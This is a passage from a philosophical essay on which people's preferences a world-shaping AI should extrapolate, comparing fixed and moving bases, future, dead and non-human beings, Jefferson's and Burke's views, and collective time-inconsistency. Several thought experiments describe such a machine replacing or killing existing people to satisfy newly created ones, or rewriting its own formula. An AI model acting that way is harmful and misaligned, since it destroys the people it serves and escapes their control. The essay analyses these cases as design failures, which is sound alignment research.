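Yudkowsky points out that two of his three reasons for excluding mammals would also justify the builders in extrapolating only their own wishes. If it is right to include everyone else, the builders' extrapolated wishes will lead to their inclusion. If other people's wishes contain something horrible, the builders will be glad to have left them out. He therefore relies on agreement to keep the group from shrinking to the builders alone, since other people can get angry at builders who want to take over the world.

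The likelihood that people would agree on including all of humankind does not fully justify doing so. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* accepts that this is the group people would naturally settle on, but still prefers to start from a chosen subset. The argument from agreement also protects only people who can help or hinder the project, so, like jimmy's argument from trade, it leaves out an uncontacted tribe that can do neither.

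In 2004 Yudkowsky had relied more on fairness, writing that programmers are ordinary people who do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were building such a machine and honestly afraid of getting it wrong, and he asked what advice they and he could give each other. They could not persuade him, an atheist, to extrapolate only Muslims' wishes, so they would tell him to extrapolate the wishes of the whole world. He would give them the same advice. A man called Dennis says that he should own the world, and Yudkowsky replies that advice about the machine must still make sense after the adviser's name is deleted.

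This test rules out "Dennis decides", but its implications for generations are less clear. "Whoever is alive when the machine starts" passes because it names no one. "Whoever builds the machine" also passes, but Yudkowsky rejects it as unfair to people who did not build it. Someone born in 2200 can make the same objection to a rule that favours whoever was alive when the machine started. To limit the base to those people, Yudkowsky needs a form of fairness that requires builders to share control with all their contemporaries but not with people born later.

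Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a comment under the Arbital article that including only living people is not an especially obvious choice. He imagined several people with different proposals. One wants to give equal weight to everyone alive, another to every creature whose wishes a machine could plausibly extrapolate, and another to every human who has ever lived. A rich woman wants to weight people by their current influence. A woman with many children wants to give weight to the people who would have existed in future generations. Christiano thought that none of these proposals was natural enough to rule out arguing for the others.

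He also doubted that equal votes would prevent a fight. The usual way to stop people from opposing a project is to give each of them enough influence that they gain nothing by defecting. Equal votes would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, the people best able to cause trouble. One can answer that equal shares are easy to state and check, whereas an elaborate division would invite prolonged haggling. But that defends equality as a convenient compromise among people with bargaining power, and the unborn have none.

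Even if the machine creates enormous wealth, some wishes will still conflict. Christiano accepted that with enough wealth, people who only want happy, normal lives would not need to fight over shares. But many people care about what happens in the world as a whole, and their wishes compete for the same resources. With more wealth, C may get a meadow somewhere else, but the forest beside her house still cannot be both kept and cleared.

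### A selfish majority

Extrapolation might also reveal that most people are selfish. In 2004 Yudkowsky considered a world in which only 20 percent of people care about being kind to others. The rest might vote to let anyone with computing power use it as they like, including to create conscious beings and torture them. This rule would pass because it harms none of the six billion voters except those who care about fairness. The victims would have no vote because they would not yet exist when it was held.

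Yudkowsky thought this could happen, but he would not let the programmers adjust the result. At most, he suggested a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Even that worried him, because he was not sure that people in the past should be able to veto the future. If Americans in 1800 could have seen their country in 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. Ancient Greeks might likewise have cancelled the result of their own extrapolation because it contained no glorious deaths.

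On Arbital he proposes a check in stages. The machine first extrapolates the wishes of everyone on Earth. It then separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed, and lets them approve or reject the first result but not amend it. If they reject it, the machine extrapolates everyone again but leaves out those who, given unchecked power, would neither consult other people's wishes nor care about their welfare. The contributors then vote on the new result, and if they reject that too, the machine shuts down safely.

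Yudkowsky defends the filter as poetic justice, since somebody who thinks it acceptable to act alone, without regard for others, has no grounds to complain when others act alone to exclude him. The contributors vote as they would after reflection, so the filter is less likely than a human judge to reject an outcome merely because it is unfamiliar. But it gives the contributors a power that nobody else has, which shrinks the base part of the way towards the builders. The beings whom the majority would enslave still have no vote, so they are safe only if the contributors, on reflection, would care about them.

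*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* argues that the extrapolated wishes of a dictator or a scammer would still be a better guide than those of a random non-human mammal, because the traits that make someone a dictator or a scammer leave enough of his capacity for reflection intact. That is a low standard, and the essay allows that humans may diverge radically from one another as they reflect. If the essay is right, there is less reason to fear a selfish majority, but also less reason to fear a machine that serves only its builders, which weakens the case for including everybody.

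A small minority could also be dangerous. Yudkowsky had hoped that a few people who care strongly about animals could protect them by bargaining, under a scheme that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed for settling disputes between ethical theories. Each participant has limited influence and can concentrate it on the decisions that matter most to her. Most people would gain little from hurting animals, so they would give way. One could hope that bargaining would protect future people too.

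But as Thomas Cederborg pointed out, in Bostrom's original version a randomly chosen participant becomes dictator if the bargaining fails. Suppose that 1 percent of participants would create hell for everyone else, that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and that every other dictator would create heaven. Failure is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to everyone else, which is slightly worse than nothing. The 1 percent could demand control of the entire future in return for doing no harm. In a note added to the article in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to bargain from that starting point.

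### Copying oneself before the cut-off

Dai showed in a 2010 short story that a fixed base also gives people a reason to create more people whose wishes will count. The villain, Dr. Evil, fills the world with versions of himself just before the extrapolation begins, so that their wishes outweigh everyone else's. If eight billion people were alive and he made 80 billion copies, he and his copies would make up about ten-elevenths of the base.

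The machine has nothing to gain from creating people after T0, but anyone who knows the date in advance can gain influence by creating them before it. Copying people is the most efficient method, but a government could instead encourage births among people who share its views, or keep its supporters alive longer than its opponents. A scientist could also gain influence by accident, if he made a trillion copies of himself to work on a problem and the date arrived before he had merged them. A list that closes on a known date gives people a reason to fight over the machine's starting conditions, which Yudkowsky had wanted to avoid.

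Builders could choose a date in the past, before copying was possible. That would defeat Dr. Evil, but it would exclude everybody born since, and choosing the date would also mean choosing the voters. Or they could count all the copies of one person as a single voter, but the copies may have lived separate lives for years, and at some point they are different people. Builders could also ask present people to decide, on reflection, which possible people should count, and then extrapolate the wishes of that whole group. This would make it matter less who happened to be alive at T0, and it might bring in the unborn. But if the copies already make up most of the base, they will also dominate the decision about who should count.

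### Including non-human minds

The philosopher Adrià Moret makes the strongest case for also extrapolating the wishes of beings other than existing humans. His paper *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* compares Yudkowsky's plan with two others, one that extrapolates only the wishes of the chief executive of the company that builds the machine and one that extrapolates only the wishes of men. Hardly anyone would accept the first of these just because the executive might, on reflection, care about everyone equally. Moret argues that animals and future digital minds are in the same position under Yudkowsky's plan, and at greater risk, because humans tend to care less about them than about other humans. His main evidence is factory farming.

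This weakens the argument that the machine can always add excluded beings later. If including animals at the start made no difference to the outcome, nobody would have a reason to resist it. Those who resist presumably expect the animals' votes to change the outcome, in which case the animals' interests will not get the same weight without those votes. Moret also thinks simplicity is a poor reason for stopping at living humans, since extrapolating one person would be simpler still. In reply to the worry about strange wishes, he argues that the wishes of any cruel plan's victims would count too, and that few desires are stronger than the desire to escape extreme suffering.

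Moret concedes that trying to include all sentient beings might provoke a backlash that leaves non-humans worse off than Yudkowsky's plan would. That risk is a reason to be careful about pressing for their inclusion, but it does not show that the future should be based only on the extrapolated wishes of living humans.

Moret would add future beings only once they exist, so at each moment the machine would serve the extrapolated preferences of every sentient being then alive. He rejects the alternative of serving whoever will exist after the machine has acted, because it would reward the creation of easily pleased digital minds, as the all-persons rule does. His rule is Dai's moving base, extended to animals and machines and applied to extrapolated preferences. He expects it to be safe because the beings in the base would understand the rule and would not want to create new beings who would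 outvote them.

But the same foresight gives A and B the reason that Dai's machine had for rewriting itself. If they still prefer the forest on reflection, they will want the list closed before C, D and E can join it. To keep the list open, the builders would have to forbid the machine to change that part of its formula, even if everyone then alive wanted it changed.

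## The case for counting future people's preferences in their own right

If A and B close the list before C, D and E are born, they exclude three people only because they were born later. According to the argument from parity, a person's date of birth is no reason to count them for less. The economist Kenneth Arrow sets out the reasoning in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995). A moral judgment can treat people differently only because of some property that matters morally, such as how rich they are, and not merely because of who they are. If people in 2200 will be richer than us, we have a reason to make smaller sacrifices for them, but their distance from us in time is not a further reason. Economists already count everyone equally when they weigh the costs and benefits of short-term policies, and Arrow asks why they should stop when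 the effects come later. Rules for storing nuclear waste reflect this thinking. Regulators want the chance of a leak to be very small for the next ten thousand years, which would make no sense if they discounted later deaths even modestly.

In their paper against discounting, Cowen and Parfit ask you to imagine learning, just after you turn twenty-one, that you will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted another helping of dessert. It would be no comfort that Cleopatra lived first. Yet discounting at only 1 percent a year over the two thousand years between you makes one death in her time count as much as more than 400 million deaths now, so her dessert could outweigh your life. A machine in Cleopatra's Egypt that counted only the preferences of people alive then would have given your wish to live no weight, unless one of them happened to care about people like you.

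Almost any moral theory condemns causing the victim's death in this example. One could agree that Cleopatra should not have done it and still deny that anyone in ancient Egypt had to consider the victim's taste in landscapes. Thomas Nagel argued in 1986 that if he badly wants to climb Kilimanjaro, other people have little or no reason to care whether he succeeds. But a defender of the fixed base cannot use Nagel's argument to dismiss C's preference, because the fixed base includes A's and B's tastes in landscapes. If A's liking for forests counts, C's liking for open land should count too, and if neither counts, the machine has no reason to keep the forest for A.

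### Drawing a line between people who overlap

Dai's complaint that T0 is arbitrary is a special case of the parity argument. Two children born a few hours apart, on either side of T0, could sit side by side at school for ten years, yet the machine would count only the older child's preferences. Many legal cut-offs are also arbitrary, including the voting age, but the voting age only delays a person's vote, whereas T0 would exclude the younger child permanently.

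*“Future generations” are already here* (2012), a post on the academic group blog Crooked Timber, criticises the habit of treating the present generation and the unborn as separate parties. Grandparents, parents and children are alive together, so a policy that discounts later well-being also discriminates against young people who already exist. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, with 25 years between generations, a mother's lifetime well-being counts for about twice as much as her daughter's.

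Crooked Timber's *Discounting and impatience with overlapping generations* extends this into a general argument. If we always treat people who are alive at the same time as equals, we must treat present and future people as equals. A woman alive today is her granddaughter's equal, the granddaughter will be the equal of her own grandchildren, and so on.

The chain holds only if the decision-maker keeps the same ranking from generation to generation. Under the moving base, the machine treats everyone alive as an equal each time it decides, but gives C no weight until she is born. Under the fixed base, it treats everyone alive as an equal only at T0. Both rules are consistent, but a defender of the fixed base has to explain why equality among the living matters at T0 but not later.

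### Whether parity demands too much

Arrow did not accept that all generations should count equally. Following the economist Tjalling Koopmans, he imagined a world that lasts forever, in which the first generation has a single chance to invest. Each unit it gives up produces a small benefit for every later generation. If all generations count equally, these benefits add up without limit, so however much the first generation gives up, it should give up more. If every generation can invest, the required sacrifice is less extreme but still severe. In a standard model, the best share of income to save is 1/θ, where θ measures how quickly extra income becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. The estimates Arrow cites put θ at 1.5 or less, so each generation should save at least two-thirds of its income. Arrow thought this an unacceptable strain and tentatively suggested discounting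 future well-being by about 1 percent a year.

Arrow's figure gives people a century from now more than a third of the weight of people today, whereas the fixed base gives them none. Over two thousand years, however, it produces the Cleopatra result. Parfit's idea of limiting how much any generation must sacrifice deals with the strain and avoids this result. In his paper, Arrow also revived a similar idea, a model by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak in which each generation accepts that all generations matter equally but does not feel bound to sacrifice itself completely. A person can hold both attitudes without contradiction, just as she can believe that a stranger's child matters as much as her own and still spend most of her money on her own.

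Partiality of this kind might also justify some discounting. Most moral philosophers think that living later should not in itself make a person count for less, but Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that they may have neglected agent-relative reasons, which one person has and another lacks, such as a mother's reason to feed her own child first. A generation might similarly have more reason to help its children than its distant descendants.

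Parfit raised two objections to discounting on grounds of partiality. A father may buy his daughter presents that he does not buy for other children, but he may not poison other children to benefit her, so partiality gives no reason to discount grave harms. The discount also has to stop growing, because we owe something even to complete strangers. Partiality may therefore let A and B give C's wishes less weight than their own, but it does not show that they may ignore C.

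### Hanson's dealism

Hanson went further than treating present and future people equally. In the comments on *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, he presented dealism as his version of utilitarianism. He described deals as varying in how many creatures they cover, from a dictator enforcing his passing wishes on everything to a deal that weighs the preferences of every creature that has ever existed or ever could. Hanson thought that stopping short of the widest deal might put one on a slippery slope, and he asked what principle could separate the creatures who count from those who don't.

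His challenge is useful even to people who reject dealism, because they can test any principle that excludes future people by asking whom else it would exclude. If future people don't count because they have no power, then subsistence farmers don't count either. Excluding them because nobody knows what they want would also exclude members of uncontacted tribes, and excluding them because they don't exist yet would also exclude a baby due next month.

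However, excluding creatures who will never exist leaves out nobody who will ever live, so a designer could exclude them without being led to count only her friends. The slippery slope is therefore a good argument against excluding future people, but a weaker one for including every creature that could exist.

Dai asked why creatures with little to offer should get any weight in a deal. Hanson replied that deals can be lopsided, so such creatures may get little. He then relied on the weight they gain when someone with more to offer cares about them.

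C, who is unborn, has nothing to offer A and B. Suppose A would give up three points' worth of her own wishes to help C, while B would give up nothing. C then gets whatever those three points can provide, and if A loses interest, C gets nothing. Hanson began by arguing for the widest possible deal, but his answer gives future people only the weight Kutta thought they should have, which depends on how much people alive now care about them.

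Hanson also claimed that the best deals look much like maximising a weighted average of the utilities of everyone affected. If so, a deal would resemble one of Dai's sums, weighted by bargaining power. Dai disagreed. Suppose that A scores keeping the forest at 10 and clearing it at 2, C scores them at 2 and 9, and both score clearing half of it at 5. Clearing half is an obvious compromise, and neither of the other plans is better for both. But no weights give it the highest weighted average, because whenever A's weight is low enough for clearing half to beat keeping the forest, clearing all of it scores higher still. Tossing a coin between keeping and clearing would give A an expected score of 6 and C 5.5, which is better for both than clearing half. Hanson's claim therefore holds in this case if both are willing to gamble. Even then, C's weight would depend on bargaining power, which she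 does not have.

In *Dealism, Futarchy, and Hypocrisy*, a later essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson separated dealism from utilitarianism. Preference utilitarians claim that giving everyone more of what they want is morally right, whereas dealism, he now wrote, makes no moral claim. It describes policy discussions as people trying to get what they want with the help of shared advisers, who point them towards outcomes in which nobody can get more without somebody else getting less. People not yet born take no part in these discussions, so an adviser has no reason to mention them unless a client cares about them. Hanson added that people like to pretend morality matters more to them than it does. If he is right, the unborn will get less from such deals than people's talk about posterity suggests.

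### Why equal weights cancel out

RobinZ had pointed out that if every logically possible utility function gets equal weight, the functions cancel out. In the forest example, A scores keeping the forest at 10, clearing it at 2 and replacing everyone at 0. An imaginary creature with the opposite tastes scores them at 0, 8 and 10, so each option totals 10. Every other possible creature also has an opposite, so all the options tie and the machine has no reason to choose one over another. Equal weighting ignores the fact that A exists and her opposite does not. There are also infinitely many possible functions, so without a rule for pairing them, the total depends on the order in which they are added.

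Unequal weights could break the tie. One might favour simpler preferences, but "the opposite of what A wants" is hardly more complicated than "what A wants", so the two would still almost cancel. Another commenter proposed letting existing creatures break the tie by having the machine create the creatures they want to exist and then try to satisfy them. The machine could then act, but C would count only if A and B wanted her to exist, so her influence would again depend on the altruism of those who already exist.

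A more natural idea is to weight creatures by how likely they are to exist, so that A counts fully and her imaginary opposite hardly at all. But the machine's own decisions affect these probabilities. This makes the preferences choice-dependent, meaning that their content, or the existence of the people who hold them, depends on the decision they are supposed to guide. In a symposium in Fehige and Wessels's *Preferences* (1998), seven philosophers discussed this difficulty in connection with contraception, abortion and population policy, where people already make choices of this kind.

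### Which preferences to leave out

Parfit uses an example in *Reasons and Persons* to show why satisfying more preferences need not make things better. He imagines offering to improve your life by addicting you to a drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for an injection, and he will make sure you always have one. The drug is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and the desire hurts only if you go without. If a life is better the more strong desires it satisfies, you should accept, but most people would refuse.

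Parfit suggested counting only global preferences, which concern a large part of one's life or one's life as a whole. Most people would rather not be addicts, even with a guaranteed supply, and under his suggestion this preference outweighs the desires for the drug that would be satisfied on thousands of mornings. But this does not help A and B. The scores in the forest example already rank whole histories, and the ten newcomers entirely favour the history in which they replace everyone, so the machine still replaces everyone.

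Even a person's preferences about her whole life can change with her brain chemistry. A commenter under Dai's post described a friend who had been addicted to heroin. The friend knew he was failing out of school and slowly dying, but didn't care as long as there was more heroin. The commenter feared that a machine serving preferences as they change would eventually lead everyone to something similar, but thought that tying the machine to the preferences of unaltered humans living today would leave no room for growth.

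Christoph Fehige's *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998) offers a more radical solution, which he calls antifrustrationism. On this view, a frustrated preference is bad, but a satisfied preference is no better than no preference. In one example, we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give a woman, Kate, a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Kate now has one more satisfied preference, but we do not seem to have done her any good. Johann Frick has used promises to explain how reasons can work in this way. You have a reason to keep a promise you have made, but this gives you no reason to make more promises just so that you can keep them.

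In the forest example, the machine can measure frustration by how far each score falls short of 10. If it keeps the forest, A and B are fully satisfied and C, D and E are each 8 points short, for a total of 24. If it clears the forest, A and B are each 8 points short and C, D and E are each 1 point short, for a total of 19. If it replaces everyone, A and B are each 10 points short and the newcomers are fully satisfied, for a total of 20. The machine therefore clears the forest. The newcomers no longer give it a reason to kill anyone, because their satisfaction doesn't offset anyone else's frustration.

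But the margin is only one point, and later people can be frustrated too. With five successors instead of three, clearing the forest would cause 21 points of frustration, so the machine would replace everyone, killing A and B to prevent five people from being slightly dissatisfied. Killing A and B without creating anyone would score equally well, since the newcomers add nothing to the total.

Suppose the machine could keep the forest and let A and B live out their lives without successors. If they do not mind being the last people, nobody is frustrated and this is the best option. If they do mind, it is still best in the original example unless their average score for it is below 0.5, which means disliking it almost as much as being killed. In general, antifrustrationism implies that no world can be better than one without preferences. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*, an older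 page from a research group concerned with preventing future suffering, lists eight published critiques of the view and gives defending it a priority of eight out of ten. Anyone defending the view would need to explain why it would not matter if nobody who could enjoy being alive ever existed.

R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher who influenced many preference utilitarians, thought we should take possible people's preferences into account. In "Abortion and the Golden Rule" (1975), he extended the rule that we should treat others as we want them to treat us. If we are glad that nobody prevented our birth, we have a reason not to prevent the birth of someone who would be equally glad. He recognised that other considerations can outweigh this reason, such as the effects of a larger population on everyone else.

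Hare's reasoning seems right for C, who would be glad to live whatever happens to the forest. But the ten newcomers would be glad to live too. If the machine counts them only in the history where they exist, replacement gets its usual 100 points. If it counts possible people in every history, including those where they never live, it needs a list of possible people. A machine that could create any creature would have to list every possible creature, and their preferences would cancel out.

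Hare thought that people usually do best to follow simple rules, such as a rule against killing, because they are biased and short of time when they try to calculate consequences. He contrasted people with an imaginary "archangel" that has superhuman powers of thought and no human weaknesses, and so can work out the best action directly. Dai's machine is much more like the archangel, so Hare's reason for following rules would not stop it from replacing everyone.

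In "Prudence for Changing Selves" (2006), Krister Bykvist discusses preferences that depend on which choice a person makes. His example is a person who will wish she were single if she marries, and married if she stays single. He argues that she should judge each life by how she would feel about it while living it, rather than while living the other.

In the forest case, suppose that people come to like whatever surroundings they grow up in. C, D and E will score the forest at 9 if they grow up with it, and open land at 9 if they grow up with that. Keeping the forest then scores 2 × 10 + 3 × 9 = 47, and clearing it scores 2 × 2 + 3 × 9 = 31. C, D and E give the same scores either way, so A and B's scores decide the result, and the machine keeps the forest. This seems a good answer if C, D and E will live in any case. But Bykvist was discussing a choice within one life. If the machine applies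 his rule to whole populations, it also counts the ten newcomers' liking for the lives they lead, and replacement scores 100, compared with 47 for keeping the forest.

The machine could refuse to count preferences that it had deliberately shaped. One of Dai's commenters found it disturbing that an AI might change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, but did not mind people changing their own. The commenter observed that there are more books on resisting short-term temptations than on learning to be content with being fat or poor, which suggests that people mostly want changes that serve their long-term interests. The machine could therefore ask whether a person approved of a change beforehand. But a newcomer had no earlier self who could have approved the preferences she started life with.

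It may be better to restrict what the machine can do. A commenter proposed that it should leave the creation of new agents to existing ones and treat killing as worse than any number of lost conveniences. The machine could not then replace everyone, so the newcomers would never exist. Under the all-persons rule, C, D and E would count as much as A and B, and the machine would clear the forest by 31 to 26.

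Another commenter objected that if avoiding death always comes first, tiny differences in the risk of killing someone would override everything else. People drive to the store for convenience even though driving might kill somebody. A ban on deliberate killing avoids this problem better than a rule against raising the risk of death. But the machine's other decisions will still affect who is born and what they like, even if it never creates anyone itself. The restrictions rule out the worst way of exploiting choice-dependent preferences, but they don't make the choice of who exists later neutral.

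### The preferences of the dead

If being born later is no reason for a person's preferences to count for less, having already died may not be a reason either. Hanson's widest deal and Dai's all-persons rule both include everyone who has ever lived. The Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, has estimated that about 117 billion people have ever been born, so there are more than thirteen dead people for each living one. Many of the dead wanted their descendants to keep a religion, a language or a piece of land.

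Counting the preferences of the dead avoids some of the difficulties of counting those of the unborn. The machine cannot change how many people lived before 1900 or what they wanted, so it cannot raise its score by creating more of them or making them easier to please. Their wishes are also sometimes easier to discover, because many left wills and letters.

Some of their preferences have lapsed. The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined a six-year-old boy who wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. If he hates roller coasters by then, hardly anyone would think he should ride one for the boy's sake. Parfit pointed out that people want some things only on condition that they will still want them when the time comes. Other preferences have no such condition. If A wanted the forest to outlive her and never changed her mind, her preference did not lapse as the boy's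 did.

Suppose A and B are dead and have only two successors, C and D, who both want to clear the forest. If the machine counts only the living, clearing wins by 18 to 4. If it also counts A and B, keeping the forest wins by 24 to 22, and two living people must put up with a forest they dislike because of what two dead people wanted. Many people would find that unacceptable. They could say that C and D have to live with the result, while A and B will never know about it. This reason would exclude the dead but not the unborn, who will have to live with what we decide.

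However, the line between the living and the dead may be hard to draw. Another commenter asked what the machine should do with a person it has frozen to save her life. While frozen, she has no active preferences, so a machine that counted only current preferences could ignore her. Most people would say that it should still respect what she wanted, as it should for someone asleep. She might wake up and have to live with the outcome, but the attempt to save her could also fail.

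The fixed base gives a permanent say to someone who dies the day after T0 but none to someone who dies the day before. Its defenders cannot justify this by arguing that the dead will never experience the outcome, because nearly everyone in the base will also be dead within about 120 years. If the wishes of the dead do not count, the machine will then have no reason to keep enforcing those of the people in the base.

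## The case for letting each generation decide in its turn

If people's wishes lose their force when they die, the next generation may decide for itself. Thomas Jefferson reached this conclusion in Paris in September 1789, while the French were writing a constitution. In his letter *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, he argued that no generation can bind the next because "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the legal right to use a property and keep what it produces without owning it or using it up.

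Jefferson argued that a man's land stops being his when he dies. His children or creditors may get it, but only because their society's laws give it to them. If he had a natural right to charge the land with debts that outlived him, he could spend the income of several generations in advance, and the land would belong to the dead. A society may still make heirs pay their parents' debts, since it can make rules for its own members. But no higher authority makes rules for two successive generations, so Jefferson thought they were related like two independent nations. In his example, if Louis XV and his contemporaries had borrowed from Genoa, squandered the money and arranged for interest to start nineteen years later, the next generation of French people would have owed the Genoese nothing.

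Jefferson derived the figure of nineteen years from mortality tables. He first imagined a generation whose members were all born on the same day and would all die on the same day, at 55. At 21 they could borrow for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Real populations change daily, so he used the French naturalist Buffon's figures to calculate how long it takes half the adults alive at any moment to die. The answer was 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up. In a population of constant size, this is also when newcomers become the majority of adults. Jefferson concluded that every public debt, law and constitution expires at that point, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

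He also explained why the power to repeal laws could not replace time limits on them. Repeal would leave later people as free as a time limit would only if a majority could always get its way. In practice, the people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, factions take over councils, and bribes corrupt the members. A bad law therefore stays in force unless its opponents can overcome all these obstacles, but one with a time limit expires unless its supporters can renew it.

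Jefferson's rule is close to Dai's moving base. A and B may keep the forest while they live, and C, D and E may clear it when their turn comes. The main difference is that Jefferson gives the living only a usufruct, which would let them gather timber from a wood but require them to leave a wood behind. The moving base has no such condition. If A and B had wanted to burn every tree for one winter's heat, the machine would have done it, because C's wishes don't count until she is born. Jefferson was inconsistent on this point. He wrote that the living may manage the earth "as they please" during their tenure, but his case against long debts depends on their having no right to consume what later people will live on, which gives C a claim before she exists.

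### Madison's reply

Madison replied in February 1790, and some of his objections in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* were practical. A constitution that lapsed on a known date might leave the country with no government, and factions would form as the date approached. If property laws lapsed too, land would lose value as the deadline neared, and people would fight over who should own it afterwards. Steady work would seem less worthwhile, and shrewd people would profit at everyone else's expense.

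Madison also disputed Jefferson's principle. If the earth is nature's gift to the living, he wrote, they are entitled to it only in its natural state. The dead drained the fields and built the roads, and people who use these improvements take on an obligation to those who made them. Some debts also benefit people not yet born. A nation that borrows to repel an invader spares its grandchildren foreign rule, and Madison thought the United States had perhaps incurred its own debt mainly for the sake of posterity. He therefore cared less about how long a burden lasted than about whether it exceeded the benefits the dead had passed on. A sixty-year loan for a sea wall that will last a hundred years passes this test but fails Jefferson's.

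Madison's last objection was that if only express consent could bind people who come of age under existing laws, everybody would have to re-enact every law unanimously whenever someone turned 21. A majority vote wouldn't be enough, because majority rule itself rests on an earlier agreement to accept it, which new adults never made. Madison concluded that we have to treat silence as consent. He still liked Jefferson's principle as a "salutary curb" on burdens that one generation might unjustly place on the next, and would have been glad to see Congress announce it.

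Silence is evidence of consent only if objecting could have made a difference. Citizens who leave an old road law alone may well be content with it, since they could vote for representatives who would change it. But C's silence under a machine that nobody can reprogram is not evidence that C consents to it.

### Burke and Paine

Edmund Burke, a member of the British House of Commons, defended obligations between generations much more fully than Madison did. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), he described the state as a partnership in science, art and virtue. He argued that because no single generation can complete such projects, the partners include the dead and the unborn as well as the living, and the living may not dissolve the partnership when they please. Burke compared English liberties to an entailed estate, land that the current holder may enjoy but must pass on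 within the family. He thought this arrangement left room for improvement and that people who never look back to their ancestors will not look forward to posterity.

Burke also relied on Parliament's promise, after the revolution of 1688, to submit itself and its posterity to William and Mary for ever. He took this to mean that the English had given up any right to choose their own kings. In *The Rights of Man*, Thomas Paine called such "governing beyond the grave" the most ridiculous and insolent of tyrannies. He accepted that the Parliament of 1688 could act for its own constituents, but argued that nobody had authorised it to act for people a century later, and that one generation cannot own another any more than one man can own another.

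Paine wrote that an old law stays in force because the living have not repealed it, which counts as their consent. He therefore did not think laws needed an expiry date, which puts him nearer to Madison than to Jefferson. But people cannot consent in this way to a law declared unrepealable, so he regarded the clauses of 1688 as void from the start.

The fixed base would be such a law. Paine could add that Parliament could not enforce its claim, whereas Dai's machine might be able to. That would make the fixed base harder to resist but no more legitimate.

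Burke's partnership does not support the fixed base either, because it includes the dead, the living and the unborn, while the fixed base counts only one generation's preferences. A and B could not use their time in charge to exclude later people from the partnership. This puts Burke closer to the all-persons rule, but he offers no way of weighing A's love of the forest against C's dislike of it. The unborn cannot state their preferences, so in practice the living have to judge what the unborn would want.

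### Why a group can reverse its own plans

If each generation decides in its turn, a new generation may change the plans of the one before. Economists have found a more basic difficulty, which can arise even if nobody is born or dies and nobody's preferences change.

Suppose A and B share a fund that can give each of them 10 points of benefit in one year or 14 points in two. A is patient and values a point next year at 0.9 of a point now, while B values it at 0.5. Each applies the same factor again for each further year, so a point in two years is worth 0.81 to A and 0.25 to B. A planner averages their valuations with equal weight, so a point is worth 0.7 to the planner if it comes in one year and 0.53 if it comes in two.

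| | 10 points in year one | 14 points in year two |
|---|---|---|
| A, today | 9.0 | 11.34 |
| B, today | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Average, today | 7.0 | 7.42 |
| A, in year one | 10.0 | 12.6 |
| B, in year one | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| Average, in year one | 10.0 | 9.8 |

Today the planner decides to wait for the 14 points. When year one arrives, the planner averages again and takes the 10. The planner's ranking has reversed even though A always wanted to wait and B never did. This happens because B's interest in a reward fades so quickly with distance that A's opinion dominates decisions about the far future. B's opinion has more influence on the average as the date approaches.

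The planner could avoid this by choosing a compromise factor, say 0.7, and applying it again each year as A and B do with theirs, but would then sometimes overrule everyone. A point two years away would be worth 0.49, and the planner would prefer the 10 points both today and in year one. But a plan might add 48 points now, take away 140 next year and add 100 the year after. A values this change at 48 − 126 + 81 = 3, and B at 48 − 70 + 25 = 3, so both want it. The planner values it at 48 − 98 + 49 = −1 and refuses.

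Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that this problem is general. If the members of a group discount the future at different rates, any rule that respects their unanimous preferences, stays the same from year to year and never reverses itself must always follow one member, whom economists call a dictator. Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, obtained a related result for groups in which each person can have a separate stream of goods. Under his conditions, the group's ranking of plans can stay the same when all the plans are shifted in time only if everyone has the same constant discount rate. Jackson and Yariv's result suits the forest better because it covers goods that everyone has to share.

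Voting does not reliably make a group's choices consistent. Jackson and Yariv show that majorities can prefer a first plan to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, so the person with middling patience does not always decide the vote. Their result covers non-dictatorial voting methods generally, as the published version of their paper, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), also states. People deciding on a group's behalf did no better in Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiment, which asked subjects to choose for others who differed in patience. Three quarters showed the planner's bias towards near-term rewards, and fewer than 2 percent were consistent over time.

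The theorem holds only if the group has a wide enough choice of plans. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) points out that if the group is choosing only between single rewards on known dates, any constant discount rate between the members' lowest and highest rates will respect unanimity. The compromise factor of 0.7 violated unanimity only when the plan mixed gains and losses over three dates. Long-run decisions usually mix gains and losses, since one generation gives something up so that later ones can gain.

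### Consistency with a starting date

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, found that the planner can stick to its plan without following one person's preferences alone, but it has to let the weights change. If w is a person's weight at the start and β her factor for one year, her weight after τ years should be proportional to w × β^τ. In the example, A and B start with equal influence. After one year their weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.5, so A has about 64 percent. The planner now values the 14 points at 10.6, which is more than 10, so it keeps waiting as planned.

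B always has some weight, so nobody is strictly a dictator, but after ten years A has about 99.7 percent of the influence, even though B is still alive and wants the same things as before. Millner and Heal argue that this is acceptable because the shifting weights lead to the same choices as giving each person's whole lifetime a constant weight, with every year valued as it looked at the start. A couple who planned their savings together may find that reasonable, since both agreed to the plan and both live with all of it.

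Millner and Heal remark that their planner behaves as if time had a fixed origin, which makes it similar to Dai's fixed base. The starting date decides the outcome, just as T0 does. If A and B had started the planner a year later with equal weights, it would have taken the 10 points. Anyone whose weight is zero at the start also keeps a weight of zero, because zero multiplied by β^τ is still zero. If the planner applied the formula to the forest from a date when only A and B were alive, C would never have any influence.

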